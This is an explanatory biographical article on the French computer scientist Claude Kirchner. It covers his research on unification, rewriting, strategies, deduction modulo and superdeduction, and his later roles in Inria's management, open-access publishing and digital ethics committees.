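# Claude Kirchner: from rewriting research at Inria to digital ethics

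## Who is Claude Kirchner, and what was the early training?

Claude Kirchner is a French computer scientist who spent some three decades on the logic of equations and rules before turning to the ethics of digital technology. Kirchner trained in Nancy in the early 1980s and, according to ActuIA's short biography *Claude Kirchner*, set up and led a team there from 1992 for Inria, France's national research institute for digital science and technology. The team developed ELAN, a rule-based programming language, and an accompanying theory of rewriting. Kirchner then ran Inria's Bordeaux centre from 2007 to 2010, served as the institute's scientific director until 2014, and is now an emeritus research director. In December 2019, Kirchner became head of France's pilot committee for digital ethics, the CNPEN. ActuIA's *Claude Kirchner Takes the Helm of the National Digital Ethics Advisory Committee*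 reported that President Emmanuel Macron later chose Kirchner to preside over its permanent successor, the CCNEN, for a term that began in February 2025.

### Terms, equations and rewrite rules

Kirchner's first field was automated deduction, the design of programs that find or check logical proofs. These programs work on terms, which are symbolic expressions built from function symbols, constants and variables. In the term *f*(*x*, *a*), for example, *f* is a function symbol with two arguments, *x* is a variable and *a* is a constant. The symbols have no meaning of their own, so a program works only from the term's structure, even if a reader takes *f* to mean addition or the joining of two lists.

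An equational theory consists of axioms, which are equations that give the symbols their meaning, and every equation that follows from them by replacing equals with equals. Whole-number addition needs only two axioms, x + 0 = x and x + S(y) = S(x + y), where S(x) is the number after *x*.

A rewrite rule is an equation used in only one direction, to replace an expression of one shape with another. The two axioms become rules for addition when read from left to right. To compute S(0) + S(0), which stands for 1 + 1, the program first looks for values of *x* and *y* that make the left side of a rule identical to this term. This is called matching. The second rule matches with x = S(0) and y = 0, so the term becomes S(S(0) + 0). The first rule then matches the inner part, and the result is S(S(0)), or 2.

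In matching, only the pattern has variables to fill in. Unification is harder because both terms may have them. For example, f(x, a) and f(b, y) become equal once x = b and y = a. Equational unification is harder still, since the two terms need not become identical. Yelick (1985), in *A Generalized Approach to Equational Unification*, defines it as the search for a uniform replacement of the variables that makes the terms provably equal from given axioms. Ordinary unification fails on x + a = a + b, because it would need *x* to equal *a* and *a* to equal *b*, but if addition is commutative, x = b is a solution.

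Rules are useful for proof only if they terminate, meaning that no term can go on changing forever, and are confluent, meaning that the result does not depend on which rule the program applies first. Hélène Kirchner, Claude Kirchner's co-author from the first papers onwards, explains in *Preuves par complétion dans les variétés d'algèbres* (1985) that a program can then test whether an equation follows from the axioms by rewriting both sides as far as they will go and comparing them. Without termination the test might never end, and without confluence two equal terms could end in different forms, which the program would wrongly report as unequal.

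Donald Knuth and Peter Bendix had shown in 1967 how to get such rules out of a set of axioms. Their procedure, completion, turns each equation into a rule and then looks for terms that two rules can rewrite in different ways. If the two results still differ after all further rewriting, the procedure adds a rule connecting them and continues. It can go wrong because some equations have no safe direction (commutativity rewrites a + b to b + a and back again) or because some theories generate new rules without end. The Kirchners encountered both problems in their first large piece of work.

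### The joint thesis of 1982

On 27 March 1982, Claude and Hélène Kirchner defended a joint thesis at the University of Nancy I. It was a *thèse de troisième cycle*, the shorter of France's two research doctorates at the time. Jean-Pierre Jouannaud, a specialist in rewriting, supervised the thesis and chaired the jury. Gérard Huet of Inria, whose results underlie part of the thesis, was an examiner.

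Kirchner and Kirchner (1982), in *Contribution à la résolution d'équations dans les algèbres libres et les variétés*, begin with equations that ordinary unification cannot solve. Their example is f(x, a) = b. Whatever one puts for *x*, the left side still starts with *f*, while the right side is a bare constant, so the two can never be the same term. Their way out was to enlarge the language. They added a new symbol, "−", and called the resulting expressions signed trees. For a single two-argument symbol *f* the axioms are:

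- −−x = x
- −f(x, y) = f(−y, −x)
- f(−y, f(y, x)) = x
- f(f(x, y), −y) = x

The example relies on the last of these, which is like subtracting a number from both sides of an equation at school.

| Step | Signed trees | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Start | f(x, a) = b | x + 5 = 12 |
| Do the same to both sides | f(f(x, a), −a) = f(b, −a) | (x + 5) + (−5) = 12 + (−5) |
| Cancel on the left | x = f(b, −a) | x = 12 + (−5) |

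Substituting the answer back in confirms it. The first axiom turns *a* into −−a, and the last then reduces f(f(b, −a), a) to *b*. Unlike the sum 12 + (−5), which simplifies to 7, f(b, −a) cannot be simplified further, and the axioms don't let *f* swap or regroup its arguments. The equation f(x, a) = b still has no solution among the original terms, only in the enlarged set. The enlargement is legitimate because it is conservative, meaning that the new axioms never make two different minus-free terms equal.

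Interest in solving such equations came from program synthesis. In *Algebraic Manipulations as a Unification and Matching Strategy for Linear Equations* (1981), Kirchner, Kirchner and Jouannaud used signed trees to construct programs in LISP, a list-based language, from traces of what the program should compute. The method compares each trace with the next and looks for a recurrence, a fixed way of getting from one to the other. Ordinary matching can find the recurrence when the earlier expression reappears inside the later one. It fails when the expressions shrink as well as grow, a case that signed trees handle with a minus symbol that lets the program remove material. In their worked example, they found the recurrence from the first five fragments of a computation. They still needed a proof that it held for all later fragments, which they thought an automatic prover could supply.

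The thesis shows that a program can always decide whether two signed trees are equal. Completion produces an infinite set of rules here, so the Kirchners introduced "meta-rules", each a finite description of an infinite family, to prove this. They also showed that linear equations, in which at least one variable occurs only once, have a single minimal solution, up to a renaming of sorts, which can be found by the both-sides manipulation above. This method does not work for equations in which every variable is repeated, unless they simplify to a linear one. A first attempt to solve these using infinite trees failed, and the search for another method led to the two results in the thesis that apply beyond signed trees.

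One extends an algorithm that Alberto Martelli and Ugo Montanari had designed for unification without axioms. Their algorithm groups terms that have to be equal. It breaks an equation between f(s, t) and f(u, v) into s = u and t = v, merges groups that share a variable, and rejects any variable that would have to contain itself. The Kirchners adapted these steps to the first two minus axioms. Ordinary unification rejects an equation like x = −x, but under these axioms the equation has solutions such as x = f(y, −y), since −f(y, −y) equals f(y, −y). They expected the approach to carry over to other theories, where it would at least simplify the equation, though it would not always find every solution.

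The other result is a way to build unification algorithms in stages. The Kirchners showed how to use a known algorithm for a set of axioms *E* as a component of an algorithm for a larger theory, consisting of *E* and further axioms that can serve as rewrite rules. The method is a generalised form of narrowing, a technique that fills in the unknowns of an equation just far enough for a rule to apply. With the addition rules, for example, no rule matches the left side of S(0) + z = S(S(0)), or 1 + z = 2, while *z* is unknown. Narrowing tries z = 0, which gives 1 = 2 and fails, and z = S(y), which gives S(S(0) + y) = S(S(0)). Setting y = 0 then solves the equation, with z = 1. But the procedure can also try y = S(w), then split *w*, and continue forever, even though there are no other solutions.

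Endless branching of this kind is the main weakness of the technique, and the problem is severe for signed trees. The thesis offers a restriction, "basic" narrowing, that stops the process in some cases. For signed trees, even the simpler theory *E* may yield infinitely many minimal solutions, so the Kirchners had to use special variables that each stand for a whole infinite family, which allow the algorithm to finish. Jouannaud and the Kirchners published the staged construction in 1983, according to *Claude Kirchner* in dblp, a computer science bibliography.

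### Towards a general method

Signed trees had needed a specially designed algorithm, as did almost every other theory at the time. Claude Kirchner's next papers examine whether a standard procedure could derive such algorithms from the axioms. In a single-author paper of 1984, Kirchner turned the extended Martelli–Montanari algorithm into a method for a class of theories, the "decomposable" ones, and proved that it finds a complete set of solutions for every equation in them. Signed trees reappear there only as an application, without the cancellation axioms.

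Claude Kirchner's higher doctorate, the *doctorat d'État*, came out of the same project. The thesis was *Méthodes et outils de conception systématique d'algorithmes d'unification dans les théories équationnelles* ("Methods and tools for the systematic design of unification algorithms in equational theories"), Nancy I, 1985. Hélène Kirchner's thesis for the same degree, defended on 21 June 1985, and Boudet and Contejean's *"Syntactic" AC-Unification* both cite it with that title, university and year.

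The fullest statement of the idea in English is Kirchner's *Computing Unification Algorithms* (1986). Its central notion is "mutation", a step that replaces an equation by the alternatives that the axioms allow. Without axioms, two terms that both begin with *f* are equal only if their arguments agree one by one. But if + is commutative, s + t = u + v holds when s = u and t = v, and also when s = v and t = u. Each theory needs its own mutation step, and Kirchner showed that one can often read it off the axioms after completing them with a calculation like that of Knuth and Bendix. As a test, the paper solves a previously open unification problem, for the axiom (xRy)∗(yRz) = (xRy)∗(xRz).

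The procedure is guaranteed to give a complete set of solutions if it terminates, but it may not terminate. Boudet and Contejean point out that Kirchner's mutation rules can run for ever on operations that are both associative and commutative, such as ordinary addition. They proved that the rules do stop on linear equations, and used this result to build a new algorithm that first treats repeated variables as different and then reconciles their values. The general method therefore did not replace special algorithms in the case programmers meet most often, but other researchers could repair and reuse it.

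### REVEUR-3 and OBJ-3

REVEUR-3, a completion program, put the theory into practice. dblp lists two papers on it by Claude and Hélène Kirchner, from 1985 and 1987. The Knuth–Bendix procedure fails on axioms such as commutativity because they cannot safely be used as one-way rewrite rules. REVEUR-3 keeps these axioms as equations and matches and unifies terms modulo them, which is why it needs equational unification. This is slow, so Hélène Kirchner describes dividing the rules into groups and using the slower matching only for those that require it. Jalel Mzali did much of the programming. Claude Kirchner was on the jury when Mzali defended a doctorate, *Méthodes de filtrage équationnel et de preuve automatique de théorèmes*, in October 1986. Kirchner was then a *chargé de recherche*, a junior permanent researcher, at the CNRS, France's national centre for scientific research, and later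 moved to Inria. *Déduction avec contraintes et simplification dans les théories équationnelles* (Scharff, 1999) lists Kirchner on its jury page as a research director there in September 1999.

Hélène Kirchner's thesis came out of Eureca, a team at Nancy's computer science research centre. The CNRS awarded the team its silver medal. ActuIA lists Claude Kirchner among the recipients and dates the award to 1987, but Jouannaud's CNRS silver medal is dated 1986. These may be two awards or one award reported under two dates.

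By then the Kirchners were also working with Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer, two computer scientists in California, on OBJ-3, a programming language in which a program is a set of equations and runs by rewriting a term until no rule applies. dblp lists a six-author introduction to the language in 1987 and a 1988 paper by the Kirchners and Meseguer on its operational semantics, which defines exactly how a program executes step by step. OBJ-3 also lets a programmer declare one type of data to be a subsort of another, as the natural numbers are of the integers. A rule may then apply to some terms but not to others of the same shape, so the usual completion procedure does not work unchanged. The Kirchners and Isabelle Gnaedig published a version that handles subsorts in 1988. Claude Kirchner had already written with Goguen and Meseguer in 1986 on concurrent rewriting as a model of computation,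 in which a machine can apply two rules at once if they act on separate parts of a term.

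## What did Kirchner contribute to rewriting and rule-based programming?

A language like OBJ-3 can apply its rules in any order as long as they are confluent. *The rewriting calculus*, a summer-school course by Cirstea, Kirchner and Liquori (2004), introduces this with a game on a row of black and white counters. Each move replaces two neighbours with a single counter, which is white if the two had the same colour and black if they differed. The player wins if the last counter is white. No move changes whether the number of black counters is odd or even, so the course's starting row, which has ten black counters, always ends in white whatever moves the player makes.

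Other sets of rules can give different results depending on the order in which they are applied. Cirstea (2000) gives an example in *Calcul de réécriture*, a thesis that Kirchner supervised at Nancy. One rule deletes a zero that stands before other items in a list, and another extracts a list's first item. Given the list 0, 1, 2, a program that extracts first returns 0, while a program that deletes first returns 1. Both programs follow the rules, which don't specify an order. The programmer can add a condition to the extraction rule so that it ignores zeros, or can leave the rules unchanged and state separately that deletion comes first. That separate instruction is a strategy, which specifies explicitly which rewrite rules to apply, where and in what order.

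It is usually better to avoid such rules in plain calculation. But as Cirstea points out, automated proof, constraint solving and logic programming all depend on being able to go back and try an alternative. A prover often has several legitimate next steps, with no way to tell in advance which will succeed.

### Rewriting logic and ELAN

José Meseguer, with whom the Kirchners had worked on OBJ-3, developed the theory behind Nancy's approach to strategies. Rewriting logic is a logic in which each deduction is a rewriting step, so that a set of rules describes both a computation and a proof system. Its statements have the form t → t′, meaning that *t* can become *t′*. Hélène Kirchner (2013), in *A rewriting point of view on strategies*, sets out the four ways of proving one:

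- Reflexivity: any term can become itself.
- Congruence: if the arguments of a function can change, the whole term can change with them.
- Transitivity: if t₁ can become t₂ and t₂ can become t₃, then t₁ can become t₃.
- Replacement: an instance of a rule's left side can become the corresponding instance of its right side.

Rewriting logic leaves out the reverse step from *t′* to *t*, which ordinary equational logic allows, so a rule can describe an irreversible change.

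Every proof comes with a proof term that records which rules were used and where. Suppose rule r₁ is a → b and rule r₂ is a → c. Then f(a, a) can become f(b, c), and the proof term is f(r₁, r₂), because r₁ acts on the first argument and r₂ on the second. A strategy can then be defined precisely as a set of proof terms. Applying it to a term returns every result that one of those proof terms leads to. For example, applying the strategy {r₁, r₂} to a returns b and c, while applying {r₁} returns only b.

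ELAN, the language Kirchner's team Protheo built at Nancy, lets the programmer write such strategies directly. The strategy dk(r₁, r₂), short for "don't know", returns all the results, here *b* and *c*. With "first one" instead of "dk", ELAN tries the rules in the order given and returns a single result, *b*. Other constructs run strategies one after another or repeat them until they fail. According to *Verification of Timed Automata Using Rewrite Rules and Strategies*, which Kirchner co-wrote in 2001, letting programmers define strategies was one of ELAN's main novelties, since many rewriting languages had a built-in order that the programmer could not change.

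ELAN was a team effort, and accounts date it differently. Hélène Kirchner places its design between 1997 and 2002 and credits Marian Vittek and Peter Borovanský in particular, while Cirstea traces it to Vittek's 1994 thesis.

ELAN programs separate calculation from search. Unlabelled rules do the calculation and are applied in a fixed order, while labelled rules are applied only when a strategy calls them. The course's program for the eight queens puzzle, which is to place eight queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another, uses both. It keeps a set of free rows and a list of the rows already chosen. A labelled rule takes any row from the set, checks that a queen there would be safe, and adds the row to the list. The strategy repeats this rule with "dk", so ELAN backtracks whenever it finds no safe row. On a smaller board with four rows, numbered 0 to 3, a first queen in row 0 never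 works. If the second queen goes in row 2, the third has no safe place, and if the second goes in row 3, the fourth has none. ELAN therefore returns to the first column, tries row 1 and reaches the solution 1, 3, 0, 2.

A second program in the course proves theorems of propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "implies". Its strategy first checks whether the goal is already an axiom, then tries the five rules that leave a single goal to prove. It applies the three rules that split a goal in two only when the others fail, which avoids doing the same work in both branches. A programmer can change the search strategy without changing the logical rules.

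ELAN was fast despite this flexibility. Cirstea and colleagues report that it computed the 33rd Fibonacci number in 0.695 seconds using the naive recursive definition, at about 16 million rewriting steps per second, on a Digital workstation with 128 megabytes of memory. ELAN remained a research language, but its approach to strategies outlasted it. Maude, a language from Meseguer's side of the collaboration, also has strategies, which its designers define with rewrite rules inside rewriting logic.

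### The rewriting calculus

ELAN still had a layer of strategies above its layer of rules. Since a single rule is already a very simple strategy, Horatiu Cirstea and Claude Kirchner looked for a calculus that would put both on the same level. They introduced it in 1998 and gave the full account in *The Rewriting Calculus* (Cirstea and Kirchner, 2001). In the rewriting calculus, or rho-calculus, a rule is itself a term, so a program can apply it, pass it to another rule or return it as a result.

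To apply the rule P → A to a term B, the calculus matches the pattern P with B and puts the values it finds into A. Four small cases show what can happen.

| Application | Matching | Result |
|---|---|---|
| (S(x) → x) applied to S(0) | x = 0 | 0 |
| (S(x) → x) applied to 0 | no solution | failure |
| (x + y → x) applied to a + b, with + commutative | x = a, y = b; or x = b, y = a | a and b |
| (a → b, a → c) applied to a | both rules match | b and c |

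The rule in the first two rows computes the number before a given one, and zero has none. In ordinary rewriting, a rule that doesn't match is skipped and its failure is not recorded. In the calculus, the failure is part of the result, so a strategy can react to it. Cirstea adds an operator, "first", that goes through a list of rules and applies the first that does not fail. The third row gives two answers from one rule because a + b and b + a count as the same term. This kind of matching draws on Kirchner's earlier work on equational theories, and the definition of the calculus leaves open which axioms the matching takes into account.

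The two founding papers collect answers in sets, with the empty set for failure. This makes the timing of a match important. For example, when the rule *b* → *c* is applied to the expression (*a* → *b*) *a*, the inner expression evaluates to *b*, so the answer should be *c*. But a program that tries to match too early compares *b* with an unevaluated expression and reports failure. In the version Cirstea and colleagues taught in 2004, an unsolved match stays in the expression as a pending problem. Once the inner expression becomes *b*, the match succeeds and the answer is *c*.

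The lambda-calculus, Alonzo Church's theory of functions, is the case where the pattern is a single variable. Its function λx.t replaces *x* with its argument *u* throughout *t*. The rule x → t does the same, since a variable matches anything. So (x → x) applied to *a* gives *a*, as the identity function does. Two strategies are also easy to compose with the rule x → r₂(r₁ x), which applies r₁ to its argument and then r₂ to the result.

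This generality allows computations that never end. Applying the rule *x → x x* to itself produces the same expression again, forever, as with the corresponding lambda-term. Confluence can also fail, meaning that the result can depend on the order of evaluation. For example, the pattern *x y* matches any application of one expression to another. If the rule *x y → x* is applied to *(z → z) a* before that expression is evaluated, the result is the rule *z → z*. If the expression is evaluated first, it becomes *a*, which the pattern does not match. Cirstea and Kirchner gave conditions under which the order of evaluation doesn't matter. The 2004 course uses one from Vincent van Oostrom, who had studied lambda-calculus with patterns. It excludes patterns in which a variable occurs twice or stands in the place of a function, as *x* does in *x y*.

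*Introduction to the Rewriting Calculus* uses the calculus to define exactly how ELAN programs run, which was one reason for inventing it. Hélène Kirchner and Oana Andrei developed a variant that uses terms from biochemistry to model autonomous systems, such as software that detects and repairs its own failures. The system's objects and rules are all "molecules" in the same mixture, and a rule can create other rules. PORGY, a program that displays such systems as graphs, implements the variant.

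### Theorem proving modulo

Proofs mix calculation with reasoning, and a formal proof normally has to spell out both. Claude Kirchner (2008) shows how awkward this is in *Weaving computation and deduction*, using a proof that 1 + 1 = 2. The proof takes eleven steps from the usual axioms for addition and equality, and most of those steps only substitute numbers for variables. Turning the two addition axioms into rewrite rules reduces the proof to two steps.

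Dowek, Hardin and Kirchner (2003), in *Theorem Proving modulo*, worked out the general method, which they had first presented in 1998. They divide a theory into rules for computing and axioms for reasoning. Two statements count as the same if computation turns one into the other, and each step of a proof works "modulo" this equivalence. For example, 2 + 2 = 4 reduces to 4 = 4, which is an instance of x = x and needs no further argument. Someone who has proved A and "A′ implies B" may conclude B whenever A and A′ compute to the same statement. An earlier version, also called *Theorem Proving Modulo*, places the boundary between the decidable and the undecidable, since a program can always finish the computing but no program can settle every question of proof.

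Rewriting had traditionally applied to terms, such as 2 + 2. Dowek, Hardin and Kirchner also let it apply to statements. In ordinary arithmetic, a product is zero only if one of its factors is, which gives the rule

x ∗ y = 0 → (x = 0 or y = 0).

Kirchner uses it to prove that for any *a* there is a *z* such that a ∗ a = z implies a = z. With z = 0, the assumption a ∗ a = 0 rewrites to "a = 0 or a = 0", so a = 0.

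To find such proofs automatically, the three designed ENAR ("extended narrowing and resolution"). In resolution, a standard technique, the prover assumes the opposite of the goal and combines statements until it reaches a contradiction. ENAR adds narrowing, the technique from the 1982 thesis, so that the prover can also rewrite statements that contain unknowns. The three proved ENAR complete with respect to their proof system. They also showed that higher-order logic, which can quantify over functions and properties as well as objects, can be expressed in the framework as a first-order theory with suitable rules.

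Any set of rules can be replaced by axioms that prove the same theorems, but Kirchner argues that deduction modulo is more than a tidier notation because the proofs are very different, above all in length. Samuel Buss had proved a conjecture of Kurt Gödel about successive levels of arithmetic, where each level covers more complex sets than the one below. Some families of theorems have proofs within a fixed length at one level, but no fixed length is enough for all of them at the level below. Guillaume Burel, whose thesis *Bonnes démonstrations en déduction modulo* (2009) Kirchner supervised, found rewrite rules that remove this gap, leaving the lower-level proofs longer by at most a constant factor. A checker still has to redo the computation that the shorter proofs leave out.

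A more serious difficulty is that deduction modulo can destroy cut elimination, the property that any theorem with a proof that uses lemmas also has one without them. Gerhard Gentzen proved in 1934 that pure logic has this property. Automatic provers rely on it because it lets them work with pieces of the goal instead of guessing useful lemmas. Kirchner takes an example from Marcel Crabbé, the rule A → (B and not A). Suppose B is true. If A were also true, the rule would make A false, so A must be false. But then B and "not A" both hold, which is what A stands for, so A is true. B is therefore impossible, but the proof has to go through A, which doesn't appear in the statement B.

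Adding the rule B → false repairs this case. Burel and Kirchner developed a general completion procedure for finding the missing rules, similar to the one Knuth and Bendix had devised for equations. No program can decide for every set of rules whether cut elimination holds, but it holds for many useful theories, including a version of arithmetic.

Deduction modulo seems to have had the widest influence of all the work from this period. The MaRDI portal, a database of mathematical research, links 62 later items to the 2003 paper, including work on model checking and on the B method, a technique for developing software with proofs. Denis Cousineau and Dowek applied the idea to type theory in 2007, and their system is the basis of the proof checker Dedukti.

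### Superdeduction

Deduction modulo changes which statements count as equal but keeps the same steps of reasoning, while superdeduction changes the steps themselves. *Principles of Superdeduction* (Brauner, Houtmann and Kirchner, 2007) starts from the definition of set inclusion, where X ⊆ Y means that for every x, x ∈ X implies x ∈ Y. In a standard formal system, even A ⊆ A takes eight steps to prove, because the proof has to apply the definition to A and then break down its "every" and "implies". A mathematician would just take an element of A and observe that it is in A.

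Their system turns the definition into two inference rules that work this way:

- To prove X ⊆ Y, take an arbitrary *x* in X and prove that *x* is in Y.
- To use X ⊆ Y, choose any *t*, prove that *t* is in X, and then assume that *t* is in Y.

With the first rule, proving A ⊆ A takes two steps. A program can derive such rules. It applies the standard logical rules to the definition until no "and", "implies" or "every" is left to take apart. Whatever remains to be proved becomes the premises of the new rule, and the defined expression, here X ⊆ Y, becomes its conclusion.

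The order of the steps matters when a definition contains several quantifiers ("for every" or "there is"), because taking them apart in the wrong order can block a valid proof. Brauner and colleagues solve this by splitting the definition at the critical places and naming each separated part. In the definition of the natural numbers, this separates out the condition that if *m* has a property, so does *m* + 1. Mathematicians already call this condition heredity, and the resulting rule for using the definition is ordinary proof by induction.

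The three authors proved that superdeduction yields exactly the same theorems as standard logic with the original definitions, and that cut elimination holds under certain conditions on the definitions. They credit the starting point to Benjamin Wack, who had designed a related system, supernatural deduction, as a logical reading of the rewriting calculus.

They wanted a new kind of proof assistant that would turn part of a theory into computation and another part into rules of inference, leaving only the rest as axioms. Their prototype, Lemuridæ, had an extendible logic, some basic automation and a very small proof checker. In 2008, Kirchner still listed as an open question how it should interact with established assistants such as Coq and Isabelle. Work on the theory continued with Burel (2008), whose *A First-Order Representation of Pure Type Systems Using Superdeduction* used it to express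 a large family of type theories, and Houtmann (2011), whose *Superdeduction in λ¯μμ~* connected it more directly to the lambda-calculus reading of proofs as programs.

### Tom, formal islands and access control

Pierre-Etienne Moreau and others at Nancy developed Tom, which adds patterns, rules and strategies to existing languages such as Java and C. It lets programmers use pattern matching without switching to ELAN, which few would have done. The programmer describes how the program's data correspond to terms, and the Tom compiler translates each pattern into ordinary code in the host language.

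Kirchner, Moreau and Emilie Balland generalized this approach in "Formal Islands" (2006), one of Kirchner's several papers on the subject. An island is a piece of code with a precise mathematical meaning, surrounded by an "ocean" of ordinary code. The compiler translates the island into the host language, so the finished program contains only that language and the translation needs to be right. In a 2005 paper, Kirchner, Moreau and Antoine Reilles showed how to express the correctness of the generated matching code as a logical statement that a theorem prover can check. Because the generated code can be checked, the compiler doesn't have to be correct in every case.

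Later papers extended the patterns. "Anti-patterns", from 2007, let a programmer say what a term must not look like, so that f(¬a) matches f(b) but not f(a). A type system for Tom followed in 2009. Tom was a working tool whose development did not depend on Kirchner. Balland, Moreau and Reilles published an article on its strategies for Java developers in 2012.

Between 2007 and 2009, Kirchner also applied rules and strategies to access control, the part of computer security concerned with who may do what. His main co-authors were Hélène Kirchner and Anderson Santana de Oliveira, and Daniel Dougherty also co-wrote the first paper. In their approach, a request is a term, and a policy is a set of rules that rewrites the term to a decision such as "permit" or "deny".

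Standard properties of rewriting systems then apply to the policy. For example, a hospital might have one rule that lets doctors read patient files and another that forbids anyone to read a closed file. A doctor who asks for a closed file gets "permit" from one and "deny" from the other, so the rules are not confluent and the policy contradicts itself. If the rules terminate and cover every request, each request gets an answer. Methods developed for testing equations can therefore find conflicts and gaps in a policy before anyone uses it.

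The hospital can resolve its conflict with a strategy that tries the rule about closed files first. Strategies can also combine whole policies, such as those of two departments, and the 2007 paper "Modular Access Control via Strategic Rewriting" examines which guarantees still hold afterward. It tests the approach on the combining operators of XACML, an industry standard for access policies. A companion paper from the same year covers weaving such policies into existing programs. The last paper in the series appeared in 2009, while Kirchner was running Inria's Bordeaux centre.

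## How did Kirchner move from research into Inria's management and research ethics?

When the last access-control paper appeared in 2009, Kirchner had been organising other people's research since 1992. That year Kirchner founded Protheo, the Nancy team behind ELAN, and led it as an Inria project-team. Inria does its research in project-teams, each with its own leader and programme. In 2012 it had 181 of them and shared nearly 80% with a university or another research body, according to its annual report for that year, *Le numérique, enjeu social* (2013).

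In 2002, Kirchner won a grand prize of France's Académie des sciences, awarded in the name of a Franco-Taiwanese cultural foundation. According to ActuIA, Kirchner chaired the scientific and evaluation councils of the state's computer security research programmes from 2003 to 2008, which the research ministry ran first, followed by the ANR, the national research funding agency. Such councils advise on what a programme should fund and assess the projects.

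Kirchner was also the first director of Inria's research centre in Bordeaux, one of the regional sites that house the project-teams. ActuIA and the biography attached to Kirchner's talk *Pourquoi l'éthique du numérique ?* (2020) give 2007 as the starting date, while CCNEN's press release *Le Président de la République nomme Claude Kirchner* (2025) gives 2008. All three give 2010 as the end date. Kirchner may have started work before the centre formally opened.

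From 2010 to 2014, Kirchner was Inria's general delegate for research and technology transfer. ActuIA and the 2020 biography call the post "scientific director", which omits technology transfer, the work of getting research results into use, especially by companies. In 2012, Inria's researchers filed 32 new patents and registered 127 pieces of software. About 4,400 people worked on the institute's projects that year, including people paid by its partners.

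### Episciences and open access

In these years Kirchner also took part in an effort to change how scientific journals work. Episciences is a platform for overlay journals, which review and select papers but leave them hosted in an open archive, such as arXiv or HAL, the French national archive. In *EPISCIENCES* (Berthaud, Capelli et al., 2014), Kirchner and nine co-authors divide a journal's work into four functions and argue that the archives already perform three of them.

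| Function | Purpose | Who performs it |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Establish who had an idea, and when | The archive |
| Certification | Check quality through peer review | The journal |
| Dissemination | Make the paper available to readers | The archive |
| Archival record | Keep a fixed version for later reference | The archive |

An author first deposits a paper in the archive, where anyone can read it, and then submits it to a journal. The editors send it to reviewers, the author deposits any revised version, and the editors decide whether to label the paper as accepted. The submitted version also stays in the archive. Readers therefore don't have to wait for the reviews, and they can still read useful results in papers that the journal rejects.

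Archiving a paper costs much less than managing its peer review. Berthaud and colleagues report that HAL's average cost was €14.73 per paper, while an EU-funded study estimated that most commercial journals spend about €200 per article on managing peer review alone. Episciences still has to pay for that work, and its designers hoped that research institutions' librarians might one day take on some of it. Copy-editing was another weak point, because the platform left it to the journals. It also made authors responsible for layout, although the designers knew that many would need help.

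Two computer science journals tested the system. The *Journal of Data Mining and Digital Humanities* was new. *Discrete Mathematics and Theoretical Computer Science* had been open access since the late 1990s but had no specialised staff. Moving the older journal meant running two systems side by side until the reviews under way were finished. The team also had to import all the journal's past papers into HAL with accurate descriptions, which was difficult.

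Kirchner did more to run the project than to build it. The CCSD, a service unit that Inria shares with the CNRS and the University of Lyon, designed the platform. Kirchner represented Inria on the steering committee, according to a presentation by Episciences. This committee dealt with funding and international strategy and oversaw the expert panels that choose new journals. The platform now covers all disciplines, and Episciences' *Publishing model* states that neither authors nor readers pay.

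### The turn to ethics

Kirchner was speaking publicly about ethics by April 2010, when a supplement to the magazine *La Recherche* published an interview titled "Réflexion éthique : une urgence" ("Ethical reflection: an urgent need"), which is in Kirchner's publication list on HAL. That year Inria and the CNRS each began studying whether digital research needed an ethics committee. Kirchner coordinated Inria's study and Joseph Mariani coordinated the CNRS's, as the computer scientist Max Dauchet recalls in *Pour une éthique du numérique* (2022), a collection edited by Germain, Kirchner and Tessier. Both studies concluded that digital technology should follow the example of the life sciences, which had had a national ethics committee, the CCNE, since 1983.

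Kirchner gave Inria's reasons in the 2012 annual report. The institute had always paid attention to its effect on industry, and its previous strategic plan had added its effect on other sciences and the economy. The plan for 2013 to 2017 extended this to all human activities, including transport, teaching and social relations. Kirchner argued that research with such wide effects raises deep ethical questions. In the 2020 talk, Kirchner attributed the wider revival of interest in ethics to the digitisation of society and to advances such as machine learning, and said this revival was sometimes "quelque peu opportuniste" (somewhat opportunistic).

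These are reasons for an institute or a society to take up ethics, but Kirchner doesn't explain in either text why the subject became personally important. The security work could plausibly have led to it, since it deals with trust and with who may see what, but Kirchner doesn't make that connection there.

### COERLE

In 2012, Inria set up COERLE, its committee for assessing the legal and ethical risks of research projects. Kirchner was its first chair, serving until 2018.

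COERLE met an immediate practical need by giving Inria a way to decide whether to approve projects on ethical grounds. Research funders had begun to ask about ethics in detail. Dauchet (2014), in *Les informaticiens et l'éthique du numérique*, counted 105 uses of "ethic(s)" in the European Research Council's guide for applicants to its 2013 starting grants. Applicants had to answer 26 ethical questions, about a dozen of which could apply to digital projects, such as those that used personal data or had military uses. Kirchner explained in the annual report that a research institute has to approve such projects before they can go to the European Research Council or the ANR. Some conferences and journals also require this approval before they publish a paper.

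The committee had seven members and reviewed projects one at a time. It looked at what a researcher planned to do, helped identify the legal and ethical risks, and determined whether the work needed safeguards. Kirchner cited two examples of safeguards, the informed consent of participants and a laboratory notebook.

HomeAssist, a trial of home-monitoring technology, began in south-western France in 2017, during Kirchner's time as chair. COERLE was among the bodies that approved it. In *Effectiveness of an Ambient Assisted Living (HomeAssist) Platform* (2022), Sauzéon, Edjolo and colleagues describe placing sensors in the homes of people aged 65 or over who lived alone and were frail or becoming so. The sensors registered movement, the opening of doors and drawers, and the use of electrical appliances. The system used these signals to work out whether someone had got up, made breakfast or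 gone out at night, and it could alert a caregiver if there was no activity during the day.

The researchers wanted to find out whether this helped people go on living at home. After 12 months, they could compare 73 equipped participants with 474 people from earlier studies of ageing. The trial raised an ethical difficulty because it recorded the private routines of people who might not fully understand what they had agreed to. Sauzéon and colleagues excluded anyone with dementia and required every participant to be able to understand and sign a consent form. Participants and their caregivers helped choose which applications to install, but every installation included activity monitoring.

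### Can a manager chair the ethics committee?

Kirchner remained general delegate until 2014, so for about two years the person responsible for Inria's research also led the committee that assessed its risks. Kirchner was also the institute's research-integrity officer until the end of 2018. A CERNA report published by Allistene, the alliance of French digital research bodies, lists Kirchner as an adviser to Inria's president.

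Holding both roles is a potential conflict of interest. A general delegate wants projects to win grants and produce results, but an ethics committee may have to delay or stop them. Researchers may also be reluctant to challenge a decision when the chair is one of the institute's most senior managers. But part of COERLE's job was to help researchers make their projects acceptable, and a senior chair would know the research well and could persuade researchers to take a new committee seriously.

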